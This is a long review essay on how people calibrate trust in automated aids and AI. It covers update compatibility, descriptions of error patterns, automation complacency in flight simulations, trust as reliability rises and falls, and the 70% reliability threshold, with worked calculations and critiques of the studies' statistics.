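Suppose the old Marvin is wrong about the 20 small circles in every 100 objects, and a worker has learned this. The factory then installs one of two updates, both 90% accurate. One is wrong only about the 10 small red circles. The other is right about every small circle but wrong about 10 large red squares.

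| Version | Accuracy | Compatibility | Earnings if the worker keeps the old rule | Earnings once the worker learns the new rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old Marvin | 80% | – | $3.20 | – |
| Update that errs on small red circles | 90% | 100% | $3.20 | $3.60 |
| Update that errs on large red squares | 90% | 87.5% | $1.20 | $3.60 |

Even at a compatibility of 87.5%, the worker's earnings fall by more than 60% until they notice the change. They are likely to notice late, because they have good reason to stop checking large red squares.

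Ordinary training does nothing to prevent such new errors. It minimises a loss, a number that measures how far the model's answers are from the correct ones, and treats all training cases alike. Bansal and colleagues add a penalty:

new loss = ordinary loss + λ × (loss on cases the old version got right)

The developer chooses λ. When it is zero, the old version has no effect on training. As λ grows, the new version is more likely to be right where the old one was, though it may be less accurate overall. On three high-stakes classification tasks, standard training methods did not produce compatible updates, whereas the penalty let the researchers trade accuracy for compatibility. The first gains in compatibility generally reduced accuracy less than later ones did.

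Compatibility matters only to people who have learned something about the old version. If Marvin's errors were scattered at random, a worker who accepted every verdict would earn nothing on average when Marvin was 80% accurate and $2.00 when it was 90% accurate, regardless of which objects the new version got wrong. The easier an aid's errors are to learn, the more its users can lose when it is updated.

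### Telling people the pattern

Developers could spare users trial and error by telling them where an aid fails. *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior* (Cabrera, Perer and Hong, 2023) tested this with 225 people in three tasks: spotting fake hotel reviews, labelling satellite images and identifying birds. In each task, one group worked alone, another saw an AI's answers, and a third also saw a short description whenever a case belonged to a type the AI handled badly. For example, they might read that the AI was 20% accurate for this type of case.

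Each participant judged 30 cases. The "AI" was a script that got 19 of 20 ordinary cases right, but only 2 of 5 in one difficult group and 1 of 5 in another. Among the hotel reviews, these groups were very short reviews and reviews with more than three exclamation marks. The AI's overall accuracy was 73%, although the researchers had told participants it was 90%.

In the review and bird tasks, people with the AI and descriptions were significantly more accurate than people working alone, by about 14 and 8 percentage points respectively. People with only the AI were not. However, people with the AI and descriptions were not significantly more accurate than people with only the AI in either task, so the evidence that the descriptions themselves raised overall accuracy is weak. In the satellite image task, people were already about 90% accurate alone, and neither form of help made a significant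 difference.

The descriptions helped most clearly with two species of woodpecker that the AI usually confused. People could tell the two apart well enough alone but did significantly worse when they saw only the AI's answers. Those who also got a description warning them of the confusion did better than those who saw only the answers. The description therefore seems to have kept the AI from misleading people, rather than taught them anything about woodpeckers.

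Cabrera and colleagues also suggest that descriptions made people rely more on the AI in ordinary cases, because a warning about some cases implies that the rest are safe. This is plausible, but the results do not establish it. In the review task, the descriptions raised accuracy on ordinary cases by about 7 points compared with the AI alone, but the margin of error was about 10 points.

Participants also made poor use of what they were told. A hotel review is either genuine or fake, so if the AI is right about only 20% of a certain type, the opposite answer is right 80% of the time. Someone who chose the opposite answer in both difficult groups and accepted the AI's answer everywhere else would have got 26 of 30 reviews right, or 87%. Participants who saw the descriptions averaged about 70%, less than the AI alone. But they improved over the 30 reviews, so people may need practice to use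 even an explicit warning.

### Did the descriptions change trust?

The descriptions had no significant effect on how much people trusted the AI, how helpful they found it or whether they would use it again. Cabrera and colleagues had expected all three ratings to rise. But a description could raise some people's trust by showing that the errors are limited to certain cases, and lower other people's by drawing attention to the errors. A single rating of trust in the AI as a whole also would not show whether people trusted it less on woodpeckers and more on other birds, which is the change that matters most.

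The study was also too small to rule out an effect. With about 23 people in each group, a simple comparison has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.85 standard deviations, and a lower chance of detecting a smaller one.

Few other experiments address this question, and *Navigating AI Errors* (2026), a human-factors conference paper, notes that little earlier research had compared different patterns of AI error. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* reports an experiment in which 577 people could use an AI to draw diagrams. The AI failed on 10%, 30% or 50% of either the easier or the harder diagrams. People used it less when they saw more errors, but errors on easy diagrams did not reduce use significantly more than errors on hard ones. The experiment therefore gives no sign that people especially mind an AI that fails where they would expect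 it to succeed. The paper leaves to future work whether the ease of learning an error pattern makes a difference.

### Knowing when an aid fails but not what to do instead

Mozannar and colleagues (2023) tried to teach people a model's weaknesses. The teaching improved people's accuracy when a vision model helped them classify images, but not when GPT-3.5-turbo, a language model now several generations old, helped them answer exam questions. Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025) investigated why in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*.

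They first checked whether the models had any failure patterns worth teaching, using two measures:

coverage = (errors that fit the pattern) / (all errors)

error ratio = (errors that fit the pattern) / (correct answers that fit the pattern)

In the earlier example with 20 small circles and 20 small squares, the pattern "small" covers all of Marvin's errors, but its error ratio is only 1 because Marvin gets the squares right. The pattern "small red circle" contains no correct answers but covers only half the errors. A useful pattern needs both a high error ratio and high coverage of the errors. Stringham and colleagues looked for patterns with an error ratio of at least 0.5, which means the model is wrong at least one time in three.

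Such patterns in the errors existed, but some covered few of them. On a set of school mathematics problems, five types of problem met the standard for GPT-3.5-turbo and together covered 38% of its errors. For GPT-4o, a stronger model, only one type did, and it covered 11%, so a user who had learned it perfectly would have had no warning of the other 89%. Automated methods for finding the patterns also gave mixed results, and the one Mozannar and colleagues used did not recover the known patterns accurately. Their participants may therefore have learned a poor description of where the model fails.

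Stringham and colleagues also ran a user study with a different measure of success. Teaching people the patterns made them better at anticipating when the model would fail, but this benefit did not show up in the accuracy of people and model together. A person may correctly distrust the model's answer to an algebra question and still be unable to solve the question themselves. This problem cannot arise in the factory game, because its workers always have a button that gives the right answer.

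### What does a team need to beat both its members?

Suppose an AI is right about 80% of yes-or-no cases and a person about 70%. When they agree, there is nothing to choose between, so only the cases where they disagree matter. Let q be how often the team picks the right answer in those cases. The team's accuracy is then

team accuracy = P(both right) + P(they disagree) × q

Always following the AI gives 80%. To do better, the team must satisfy

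q > P(only the AI is right) / P(they disagree)

This condition follows from arithmetic alone, and Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) use it as a step in a proof in *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?* The table below shows it for unrelated errors and for errors with a correlation of 0.5, where the person and the AI tend to fail on the same cases.

| | Unrelated errors | Correlated errors |
|---|---|---|
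| Both right | 56% | 65% |
| Only the AI right | 24% | 15% |
| Only the person right | 14% | 5% |
| Both wrong | 6% | 15% |
| q needed to beat the AI | 63% | 75% |
| Best possible team accuracy | 94% | 85% |

To beat the AI, then, the person must recognise its errors well enough to do better than always deferring to it. Picking the right answer in a little over half of the disagreements is not enough. A person who knew the AI's error boundary exactly would override it only when it was wrong, and so reach the best possible accuracy in the last row. This would add 14 points if the person's errors were unrelated to the AI's, but only 5 if they were correlated, because the person would be wrong about most of the same cases. A predictable aid is therefore most useful to someone who is good at the cases it gets wrong.

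Guo and colleagues cite a 2024 meta-analysis of 106 studies in which people and AI together did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone, and beat both in only about 30% of cases. They suggest that most pairs fail because their errors are too strongly correlated. In their image-labelling data, teams scored 4.2 points higher than their better member when the correlation was below a threshold that Guo and colleagues derive, and about the same as that member when it was above. But just over half of the 4,000 pairs were below the threshold, so the data do not show that most pairs have errors that are too strongly correlated.

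The threshold is hard to use. Guo and colleagues state that for two equally accurate partners it is roughly equal to their accuracy, so better partners can tolerate more correlation. But they then write the opposite, that nearly perfect partners need almost no correlation. Their full formula gives a threshold of 0.5 for partners who are right half the time and 3.2 for partners who are right 80% of the time, which is above the maximum possible correlation of 1. They note that the formula is exact only for accuracies near 50%, yet they illustrate it with partners at 75% and 80%.

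They also examine how a team can tell whose answer to take. Their theory covers any method that combines the two answers using each partner's confidence, but not discussions that lead the partners to a new answer. Confidence helps only if a partner tends to be more confident when right than when wrong. In the image data, teams gained 2.1 points when the person and the AI were similar in this respect and 5.8 points when they differed most. A user who has learned an aid's error boundary can spot an error even when the aid is confident.

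Explanations seem less useful for this purpose. In an experiment in Bansal's thesis, with around 100 people in each condition, people judged reviews of beer and books and answered questions from a law school admission test, helped by an AI about as accurate as they were. In all three tasks, teams that saw the AI's answer and its confidence did better than either the person or the AI alone, and adding explanations did not significantly improve their results further. For the beer reviews and the law questions, explaining the AI's preferred answer made people less accurate when the AI was wrong. The explanation probably made the answer more convincing whether or not it was right, which does not help people decide when to override the AI.

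## Does a steady aid make people stop checking it?

Workers in the factory game earned more when they could learn an AI's errors, and players in the aiming game did better with a reliable agent that always erred in the same direction. But predictability may also do harm, because the user of an aid that succeeds at the same rate hour after hour may stop looking for failures and miss the ones that still occur. The aiming game was a poor test of this because players had to fire every shot themselves and so kept watching the crosshair.

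The best-known evidence comes from *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993). In its two experiments, 40 people used a flight simulation on a personal computer. An earlier report, *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992), appears to describe one of these experiments, with 24 adults.

Participants kept a moving target centred with a joystick and pumped fuel between tanks, while automation monitored four meters for faults. Sixteen faults occurred in every ten-minute block. When the automation caught one, a red light came on and the computer corrected it. When it missed one, a green "OK" light stayed on, and the participant had ten seconds to notice the stray pointer and press a key.

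In the constant condition, the automation caught 14 of the 16 faults in every block (87.5%) for some people and 9 (56.25%) for the others. In the variable condition, it alternated between these two levels every ten minutes. Reliability averaged about 72% in both conditions. After ten blocks, the researchers switched the automation off for the last two to simulate a complete breakdown.

In the first block, people with constant automation and people with variable automation did not differ significantly in how many of its failures they caught. From the second block on, people with variable automation caught significantly more, and after the fourth they caught over 80%. People with constant automation continued to catch few. They improved when the automation broke down, but still caught fewer failures than people with variable automation.

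Parasuraman and colleagues had predicted this from the psychologist Ellen Langer's idea of "premature cognitive commitment". On this view, people form a fixed opinion of a device when they first encounter it, and hold it more firmly if the device keeps behaving the same way.

The experiment varied only one kind of predictability, how steady the automation's success rate was. Faults came at irregular intervals in both conditions, so participants could not foresee which ones the automation would miss. The variable automation's success rate also changed on a regular schedule, which an attentive participant could in principle have learned.

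### Steady, or just rarely wrong?

In the original experiment, people using automation of constant reliability did about equally badly whether it caught 87.5% or 56.25% of faults. This suggests that its steadiness, rather than the rarity of its failures, was the problem. But each level had only six people, so a difference would have had to be at least about 1.8 standard deviations to have an 80% chance of being detected.

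Researchers later repeated the experiment as closely as they could, again with 24 people, and got a different result. Only the group whose automation stayed at 87.5% caught fewer failures than the others. People whose automation stayed at 56.25% caught about as many as those with variable automation. A steady success rate therefore didn't by itself make people miss more failures, at least when failures were common.

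The repeat did confirm part of the original finding. In blocks where the variable automation was also running at 87.5%, its users caught significantly more failures than people who had that level throughout. Both groups had the same number of failures in those blocks, so that number cannot explain the difference. But the variable group had experienced more failures overall, an average of 4.5 per block instead of 2. Neither experiment included a group whose automation stayed at 72%, which would have separated the effect of variation from the effect of seeing more failures.

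The repeat also recorded eye movements. People with the constant 87.5% automation left longer gaps between looks at the meters than the other participants did. This difference grew over the first three blocks but shrank from the fourth block on. If the constant automation had been slowly lulling people, they should have looked less and less. Trust ratings were not significantly higher with the constant automation, although the test had only about a 30% chance of detecting a difference. Across all participants, those who trusted the automation more caught fewer failures (r = −0.39), which fits Muir and Moray's finding that operators in the pasteurisation plant monitored the automation less when they trusted it more.

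People may respond differently to varying reliability if they know why it varies. A pilot who knows that a sensor does badly in icy air can watch it closely there and relax elsewhere. Later authors cite *The impact of context-related reliability on automation failure detection and scanning behaviour* (Bagheri and Jamieson, 2004) as evidence that people are especially likely to become complacent when nobody explains the aid's behaviour. If so, designers could keep people alert by explaining when an aid is weak, without making its performance less steady.

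### Where does attention go?

A common explanation for missed failures is that people look where they expect to find something wrong, so they have little reason to check an aid that rarely fails, particularly when other tasks need attention. In the 1993 experiments, people caught failures very efficiently when watching the automation was their only task, whether or not its reliability varied. The 2010 review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* likewise concludes that complacency occurs when manual tasks compete with the automated one for attention. A fixed opinion of the automation may therefore matter only when people are too busy to keep checking it.

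The instructions in the flight simulation probably strengthened this tendency. Parasuraman and colleagues told participants to focus on the joystick and fuel tasks because the meters would be automated, but also to watch for failures. Participants who rarely looked at the meters were therefore partly doing as they were told.

Missed failures can also make an aid seem better than it is. Suppose the automation catches 14 of the 16 faults in a block, and a person notices all 14 catches but only one of the two misses. They would judge it right 14 times out of 15, or 93%, when the true figure is 87.5%. This gives them a reason to check the aid even less, and so to miss more failures. *How do humans learn about the reliability of automation?* suggests that a mistaken impression could also last because busy operators may stop tracking how well an aid is doing and rely on their earlier judgement.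 Its experiment gave people only one task, so it did not test this.

Other results fit less well with the explanation that people look where they expect errors. In *Detecting automation failures in a simulated supervisory control environment* (2019), 96 people each monitored three automated displays that were 70%, 85% and 95% reliable. They divided their attention fairly evenly instead of watching the 70% display most, and their ability to detect failures barely changed with reliability. They may not have learned how reliable each display was, or may have found it easiest to look at each in turn. They overlooked the automation's misses about 2.5 times as often as its false alarms, and caught fewer failures when their workload was high.

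*Out of the Loop, in Your Bubble* tested whether more reliable automation makes people's minds wander. The researchers expected it would, but found no link. With only sixteen participants, they could easily have missed a moderate effect.

### When is less checking a mistake?

Missing a failure does not prove that someone was complacent. Each look at the meters takes attention from the joystick and the fuel, and if the automation rarely fails, most looks find nothing. A look is worth taking only if

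chance that it finds a failure × cost of missing that failure > cost of the look

In the flight simulation, a failure stays visible for ten seconds. The 87.5% automation fails twice in each 600-second block, so an operator who looks has a 1 in 30 chance of seeing a failure (2 × 10 / 600), provided looks are at least ten seconds apart. Checking is therefore worthwhile only if missing a failure is more than 30 times as bad as having to look. The 56.25% automation fails seven times per block, so missing a failure need only be about nine times as bad.

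The table below shows the total penalty for three ways of checking over ten minutes. Each look adds one point, and each missed failure adds either 20 or 100.

| Time between looks | Share of failures caught | 87.5% reliable, miss costs 20 | 87.5% reliable, miss costs 100 | 56.25% reliable, miss costs 20 | 56.25% reliable, miss costs 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | All | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
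| 30 seconds | One third | 47 | 153 | 113 | 487 |
| Never looks | None | 40 | 200 | 140 | 700 |

A person who looks at the 87.5% automation every 30 seconds detects one third of its failures. If each missed failure loses 100 points, this person is complacent, because looking every ten seconds would cut the total loss from 153 points to 60. If each miss loses 20 points, the same person is checking too much and would do better never to look. The detection rate is the same in both cases, so it cannot show on its own whether someone is complacent.

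The calculation also suggests why people might check a variable aid more even if they are not naturally more alert. Suppose people lose 20 points for each failure they miss and cannot tell whether they are in a good block or a bad one. Each look has, on average, a 0.075 probability of finding a failure, so it saves an average of 1.5 points, more than they lose by looking. They should therefore keep looking even in the good blocks, where looking would not be worthwhile if they knew the current failure rate.

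*A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* applies its own cost function to a flight simulation with several tasks. In that model, the best way to divide attention does not depend on how reliable the automation is. The table shows how this can happen. If the penalty for missing a failure is 100 points, checking every ten seconds is best with either version of the automation.

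When the researchers applied their model to earlier data, they found that people with constant, highly reliable automation checked it less efficiently than others did, but became more efficient with time. They conclude that this does not fit complacency. The improvement does not fit people gradually becoming complacent, but they may still have checked too little at first and then partly corrected themselves.

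The original experiment also contains some evidence that its participants checked the aid too little. Parasuraman and colleagues found no significant difference between the two conditions in how well people steered or managed the fuel, so the people who caught more failures seem to have done so with little harm to their other tasks. But with about twelve people in each condition, the experiment could have missed a sizeable drop in performance on those tasks.

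### Making an aid worse on purpose

Even if people watch a flawed aid more closely, adding flaws would reduce the number of failures they miss only if they would otherwise overlook about half or more. In the flight simulation, the alternating automation leaves people an average of 4.5 failures per block, so someone who catches 80% of them misses 0.9. The steady 87.5% automation leaves only two, so someone who catches more than 55% of them misses fewer in total, despite being less vigilant. At a 55% catch rate, that person also has about one failure per block to deal with, instead of 3.6.

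In his University of Illinois doctoral dissertation, *“Good Enough” Agents*, Rodriguez (2023) asks whether a less than ideally reliable aid can help people calibrate their trust better. In two experiments with recommender systems (526 and 529 people), he varied the quality of the recommendations, whether the system explained them and how much control people had over it. Explanations and control could lead people to trust the system too much. Lower reliability reduced this effect by leaving people more room to use their own judgement.

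In another of his experiments, 119 people made decisions with robots that differed in how physically present they seemed. Rodriguez concludes that lower reliability can help people calibrate their trust, because they see several errors and can learn from them. In a third task, 104 people worked with two AI agents to catch a moving target. The effects of lower reliability there depended on the environment and were sometimes unexpectedly beneficial.

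These results concern how reliable an aid is, not how steady its reliability is. Better calibration also does not mean that the person and the aid perform better together. Suppose people expect an aid to be right every time when it is right 90% of the time. Reducing its accuracy to 80% improves their calibration only if their expectations fall below 90%. Even then, the aid makes twice as many errors, so they may be worse off unless they catch enough of the additional ones. A designer who wants people to see more errors could instead show them examples during training, without making the aid less accurate.

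Deliberate randomness can help a group coordinate. In *Locally noisy autonomous agents improve global human coordination in network experiments* (2017), Shirado and Christakis placed 4,000 people in networks of 20, where each person had to choose a colour different from their neighbours'. They added three software agents to some networks. When these agents occupied central positions and sometimes chose at random, the median time to solve the puzzle fell by 55.6%.

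In this game, a group can get stuck when everyone has made the best choice given their neighbours' colours but some neighbours still clash. A random change can break the deadlock by forcing people nearby to reconsider. The benefit came from moving the group to a new arrangement, and nobody had to check or correct the agents' work, so the experiment is not evidence that random errors make people better at supervising an aid. An aiming assistant that occasionally pointed the wrong way would miss more missiles without helping the player, who has no deadlock to break.

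### Knowing how often, or knowing when

As with the baggage scanner, a steady success rate helps people decide how much to check, but they need a recognisable pattern in the errors to know where to look. Such a pattern can also make checking worthwhile when it otherwise would not be.

Suppose the 87.5% automation's two failures per block always occur on the same meter, and the user knows this. If looking at one meter deducts a quarter of a point, instead of the full point for all four, looking every ten seconds loses the user 15 points per block and catches both failures. Never looking loses 40 points, at 20 per missed failure, so checking is worthwhile. If the failures were scattered across all four meters, checking that often would lose 60 points and would not be worthwhile. The failure rate is equally low and steady in both cases, but knowing where failures occur reduces the points lost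 to checking.

Patterned errors could also make people better at catching familiar failures but worse at catching new ones. If the automation later broke down completely, faults would appear equally often on all four meters, and a person who watched only one would miss 12 of the 16. Similarly, the software update in the factory game introduced errors on large red squares, where experienced workers had good reason not to look.

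Some direct evidence suggests that foreseeable failures help people supervise automation. In a driving-simulator experiment, drivers put their hands on the wheel sooner and were more aware of the situation when outside cues suggested that the automation might fail. But drivers may respond to such visible warnings without having learned any pattern from the automation's past errors. Workers in the factory game did learn patterns from experience, but they had no other task and saw the result of every decision. Participants in the flight simulation had competing tasks and were not told about failures they missed, but the failures followed no pattern they could learn. To test whether patterned errors protect people from complacency, an experimenter could add them to the flight simulation, keep the overall failure rate the same, and then introduce a failure that breaks the pattern.

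## Does trust follow an aid's reliability as it rises and falls?

The automation in the flight simulation either kept one success rate or alternated between two. Many aids instead gradually improve with updates or gradually get worse as sensors wear out. If experience calibrates trust, users' trust should rise and fall with the aid's reliability. In experiments that change reliability during use, trust follows the change only some of the time.

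### Falling trust in an improving aid

Rittenberg, Holland and colleagues (2024), in *Trust with increasing and decreasing reliability*, had people judge 300 times which of two colours covered more of an image, each time with a recommendation from an automated aid. In the first experiment, the aid improved from 50% to 100% correct for one group and worsened from 100% to 50% for the other. Trust started high in the group whose aid worsened and fell as the aid got worse, but it also fell in the group whose aid improved. In a second experiment, the aid improved from 70% to 100% correct, and trust rose.

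Rittenberg and colleagues conclude that trust is hard to regain once people have used a poor aid, and they advise introducing an aid only when it is reliable enough. Their results fit this advice but don't isolate the effect of a bad start, because the groups that began at 50% and 70% were in different experiments and the aid that began at 70% was also more reliable on average. An aid that is right half the time on a two-choice question is also no better than a coin toss, and people may react differently to a useless aid than to a poor one.

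Holland, Perry and Neyedli (2024), in *Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation*, ran a similar experiment online and got a different result. They recruited 139 people and analysed 80, after dropping everyone who scored below 56.7% without the aid, about the highest score that guessing on all 300 trials was likely to produce. The aid's reliability rose or fell by ten percentage points after every 50 trials. Participants gave their own answer, then saw the aid's recommendation and could change it. Every ten trials they rated their trust on a sliding scale.

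Average trust hardly changed in either group, and the groups did not differ significantly. Holland and colleagues measured dependence as the share of disagreements in which people switched to the aid's answer. Dependence did follow reliability, rising by about two percentage points per block with the improving aid and falling by about three with the worsening one. Neither trend was significant alone (p = 0.15 and 0.05), but the difference between them was (p < 0.001).

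### What can people see of an aid's errors?

Neither experiment told participants whether their answers were right. They could judge the aid only by how often it agreed with them, and on hard images this is a poor guide. If a person is right with probability p and the aid with probability r, and their errors are unrelated, then

probability of agreement = p × r + (1 − p) × (1 − r)

| Person's own accuracy | Agreement with a 50% aid | Agreement with a 70% aid | Agreement with a perfect aid |
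|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 50% | 54% | 60% |
| 70% | 50% | 58% | 70% |
| 90% | 50% | 66% | 90% |

If someone is right 70% of the time, each ten-point improvement in the aid's reliability raises their agreement with it by only four points. They could easily miss that change, because the standard error of the agreement rate over 50 trials is about seven points. A perfect aid would still contradict them on 30% of images, so if they had expected the aid to be right about 80% of the time, their trust could fall throughout the experiment even as the aid improved.

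This could explain why trust fell in the group that started at 50%. It explains the rise in the 70% group less well, unless those people had lower expectations or were better at the task. It also fits Rittenberg and colleagues' finding that reliability influenced trust more when people were more self-confident. More accurate people get clearer evidence about the aid, and confidence makes people readier to blame the aid when they disagree with it.

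Holland and colleagues suggest another reason for the difference between the two experiments. Their participants committed to an answer before seeing the aid's, which may have changed how they viewed the advice.

Trust did not follow an aid's reliability even when people had the information to judge it. Holland and Neyedli (2025), in *The Influence of Performance Feedback on Trust and Self-Confidence*, gave 80 people the correct answer after every trial and changed the aid's reliability in the same steps. The group that began with a perfect aid trusted it more throughout than the other group trusted theirs, even though by the last block the first group's aid performed at chance and the other group's was perfect.

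The evidence for this lasting first impression is weaker than the published statistics suggest. The F of 28.1 for the difference in trust between the groups has 452 error degrees of freedom, far too many for a comparison of 80 people. Holland and Neyedli seem to have treated each person's six blocks as if they came from six different people. If each person's trust stayed the same from block to block, the correct F would be about 4.7 (p of about 0.03). Holland and Neyedli also suggest that feedback made trust more stable, but trust was just as flat in the 2024 experiment, which gave no feedback.

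People distinguish between aids when they can compare them. In *Psychophysiological markers of trust in automation* (2026), the same people watched both a model that was right 90% of the time and one that was right 60% of the time, and they trusted the first significantly more. When the weaker model recognised one letter better than another, they also trusted it more on the letter it recognised better. The players in the aiming game, who used all the agents in one experiment, also gave them very different ratings. People seem to find it harder to revise their opinion of a single aid as it slowly changes.

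### Can people depend more on an aid without noticing that it has improved?

Holland and colleagues conclude that dependence can change while trust stays the same. But people can switch to the aid's answer in a larger share of disagreements without ever noticing that the aid has improved.

Suppose someone is right on 70% of images and is less sure of their answer when they are wrong. When they disagree with the aid, they switch to its answer 50% of the time if their own answer is wrong, but only 30% of the time if it is right. With an aid that is right on 50% of images, they disagree on 50 images out of 100. The person is right on 35 of these and the aid is right on 15, so the person switches 18 times, or in 36% of disagreements. A perfect aid disagrees only when the person is wrong, so they switch in 50% of disagreements. Their measured dependence rises by 14 points even though they decide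 in the same way. In the experiment, dependence changed by roughly 10 to 15 points from the first block to the last.

Accuracy is even less informative about dependence. Rittenberg and colleagues did not measure dependence directly, but their participants became more accurate as the aid improved and less accurate as it got worse. Suppose people take the aid's answer in a fixed share s of disagreements, whether or not they are right. Then

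final accuracy = (1 − s) × own accuracy + s × aid's reliability

If people are 70% accurate on their own and take the aid's answer 40% of the time, their final accuracy is 62% with a 50% accurate aid and 82% with a perfect one. A rise in final accuracy therefore shows that people used some of the advice, but not that they used more of it as the aid improved. An experimenter could test this by comparing how often people switch to the aid's answer at each level of reliability, on images where they are equally sure of their own answer.

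### Brief failures on the road

An automated car that swerves out of its lane gives its driver much clearer evidence of unreliability than a doubtful colour judgement does. In *How Can I Trust You?*, Ebinger, Neuhuber and Kubicek (2025) tested 40 people in a driving simulator. The car drove itself along a motorway, and drivers could watch videos but remained responsible for safety. They rated their trust eight times in each 15-minute drive, on a scale from 1 to 7.

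The first drive was sunny and uneventful. The second was meant to feel risky, with heavy rain, slight swerves towards the lane marking and a threat to withhold half of the drivers' payment if they drove poorly. Average trust was 5.72 in the first drive and 3.77 in the second. In the second drive, drivers also took over more often (3.3 times against 1.3) and spent less time looking at the video (27% of the time against 42%).

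Ebinger and colleagues take this as evidence that drivers respond appropriately to risk. But the swerves also made the automation look worse, so part of the drop in trust may be a response to its performance rather than to risk. The risky drive also always came second. They argue that this order should have made a drop less likely, because trust usually grows with use.

In the third drive, the car twice swerved into the neighbouring lane for about 20 seconds. For half the drivers, both failures came early, which left time to see whether trust recovered. Their trust fell after the first failure. Ten seconds after the second failure ended, it was already rising, and it eventually recovered fully. Drivers looked at the road more when the car failed, but soon returned to their videos.

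*Factors That Affect Trust and Reliance On An Automated Aid* (Sanchez, 2006) describes a similar recovery in a 1992 experiment by John Lee and Moray, which tracked operators' trust in an automatic pump. Trust recovered promptly when the pump worked again. A failure reduced trust more if it followed a period of good service. During a long run of failures, trust began to rise, perhaps because operators had got used to a faulty pump.

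Other studies suggest that trust falls faster than it grows. In *The Development of Overtrust*, people followed a simulated 28-day trip during which a robot fed their pet. Their trust rose from 5.0 to 7.2 out of 10 in the first week, but only to 7.8 by the end of the third. After the robot malfunctioned in the fourth week, trust dropped to 3.4. In *Trust Dynamics and Verbal Assurances in Human Robot Physical Collaboration*, trust in a reliable robot rose significantly only between the first and second of five tasks, whereas trust in an unreliable one fell between most consecutive tasks.

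Trust does not always follow an aid's reliability. In *Predictive robot eyes enhance attentional guidance in cooperative human–robot interaction*, trust fell after a block without errors and rose after one with failures.

### Early errors and late errors

Sanchez studied whether the timing of errors matters in a simulated farm vehicle. His 120 participants, half aged 18 to 24 and half aged 65 to 75, spent an hour keeping a square centred on the screen while an automated system warned them of deer. They could press a key to look outside and check the system, but could not steer the square while looking. The hour was divided into 240 periods of 15 seconds, and the system made an error in 11 of them. For some participants the errors were spread across the hour, and for others they occurred only in the first or second half.

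People trusted the system less if its errors came in the second half, but they rated it only once, at the end. Those who saw errors early had by then seen half an hour of perfect performance, so their trust may have fallen just as far and then recovered.

Ebinger and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing ratings just before and after each failure. Trust fell by an average of 31% after an early failure and 35% after a late one, but the difference was not significant. With 20 drivers in each group, the 95% confidence interval is wide. A late failure could reduce trust by up to 19 percentage points more than an early one, or by up to 12 points less.

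The timing of errors affected checking differently from trust. People who saw errors throughout the hour checked the system more than those who saw them only in the first half. Sanchez writes in his discussion that they also relied on it less than people who saw late errors, but the only significant difference in his results is from the group that saw early errors. People who keep seeing errors have good reason to keep checking, so the extra checking may not reflect a lasting loss of trust.

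Sanchez also varied the type of error. For some people, ten of the eleven errors were missed deer, and for others ten were false alarms. Among younger adults with errors throughout the hour, the two groups checked the alarms about equally often in the first 30 minutes. In the last 30, the missed-deer group had largely stopped checking the alarms, while the false-alarm group went on checking them. These younger adults had learned which of the system's signals they could rely on. Older adults learned this too, but more slowly.

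### Is an aid below 70% worse than none?

A review by Wickens and Dixon is the usual source for the rule that automation does more harm than good below a certain reliability. *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) gives this threshold as 70% to 75%. Designers could use such a number to decide when an aid is ready for use, but there are good reasons to doubt that one number suits every task.

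The formula for final accuracy implies that people who follow an aid in a fixed share of disagreements, whether they are right or wrong, benefit only if the aid is more accurate than they are. Someone who is right 60% of the time would gain from a 65% accurate aid, while someone who is right 90% of the time would become less accurate by following an 85% accurate one. People who switch more readily when they are wrong can benefit from an aid that is less accurate than they are. The person in the earlier example, who was right 70% of the time and switched in 50% of disagreements when wrong and 30% when right, would benefit from any aid that is more than about 58% accurate.

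The kind of error an aid makes also matters. Sanchez describes a 2003 experiment in which Dixon and Wickens had people fly a simulated drone with an alarm for system failures. When the alarm was 67% reliable and its only errors were false alarms, people detected fewer failures than with no alarm. They detected more with an equally reliable alarm whose only errors were missed failures, but they did worse at finding targets.

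Measured reliability also depends on what is counted. Sanchez's deer warning was 95.4% reliable, but most of its successes were cases where it stayed silent because there was no deer. The version prone to misses failed to report 10 of 60 deer, so it was only 83% reliable when there was a deer to detect. A technical note from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) describes the same problem with a program that warns air traffic controllers of conflicts between aircraft. The program's accuracy can look very high or very low depending on the method of analysis.

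Zhang and colleagues tested two aids, one on either side of the supposed threshold. In each of their two experiments, 36 students classified shapes as circles or ellipses alone, with an aid that was right 82% of the time, and with one that was right 50% of the time. Each aid had its own avatar. Students used one aid per session in the first experiment, while in the second the aids appeared in random order.

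The 50% aid slowed students down in both experiments. By the 70% to 75% rule, it should also have made them less accurate, but in the second experiment they were not significantly less accurate with it than when working alone (p = 0.12). They could largely ignore its advice, though doing so took a little time. In the same experiment, the 82% aid made students more accurate on difficult shapes but not on easy ones, as we would expect if its value depends on how well people do alone.

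The first experiment is less useful for judging harm. Zhang and colleagues excluded four students who were usually wrong on difficult shapes when the 82% aid gave bad advice, because they believed these students were not engaged in the task. But people who rely too much on an aid would produce the same pattern, so the exclusions may have hidden some of the harm.

### Do people expect machines to be perfect?

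One explanation for poor calibration is that people expect machines to be flawless, so they lose more trust in a machine after a single error than they would in a person. Researchers call this the perfect automation schema. According to *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, early work found that people who held the schema more strongly lost more trust after errors. Later researchers split it into high expectations and an all-or-none belief that automation either works perfectly or not at all. The two were only weakly related, and only the all-or-none belief predicted how much trust people lost.

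People also tend to underestimate how reliable imperfect aids are, as one would expect if errors weigh more heavily than successes. Most of Sanchez's participants did so despite receiving feedback. But they may have been thinking mainly of the alarms and the deer, in which case an estimate of about 83% would have been reasonable. People who get no feedback may also underestimate an aid because they mistake their own errors for the aid's.

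High expectations may make people more attentive to an aid's performance, rather than simply less forgiving. In one experiment that Zhang and colleagues review, Barg-Walkow and Rogers told people that an aid was 60%, 75% or 90% reliable, though it was 75% reliable for everyone. Those who expected 60% or 75% underestimated its reliability, while those who expected 90% estimated it more accurately. In another, by Pop and colleagues, people with high expectations responded more strongly to changes in an aid's reliability.

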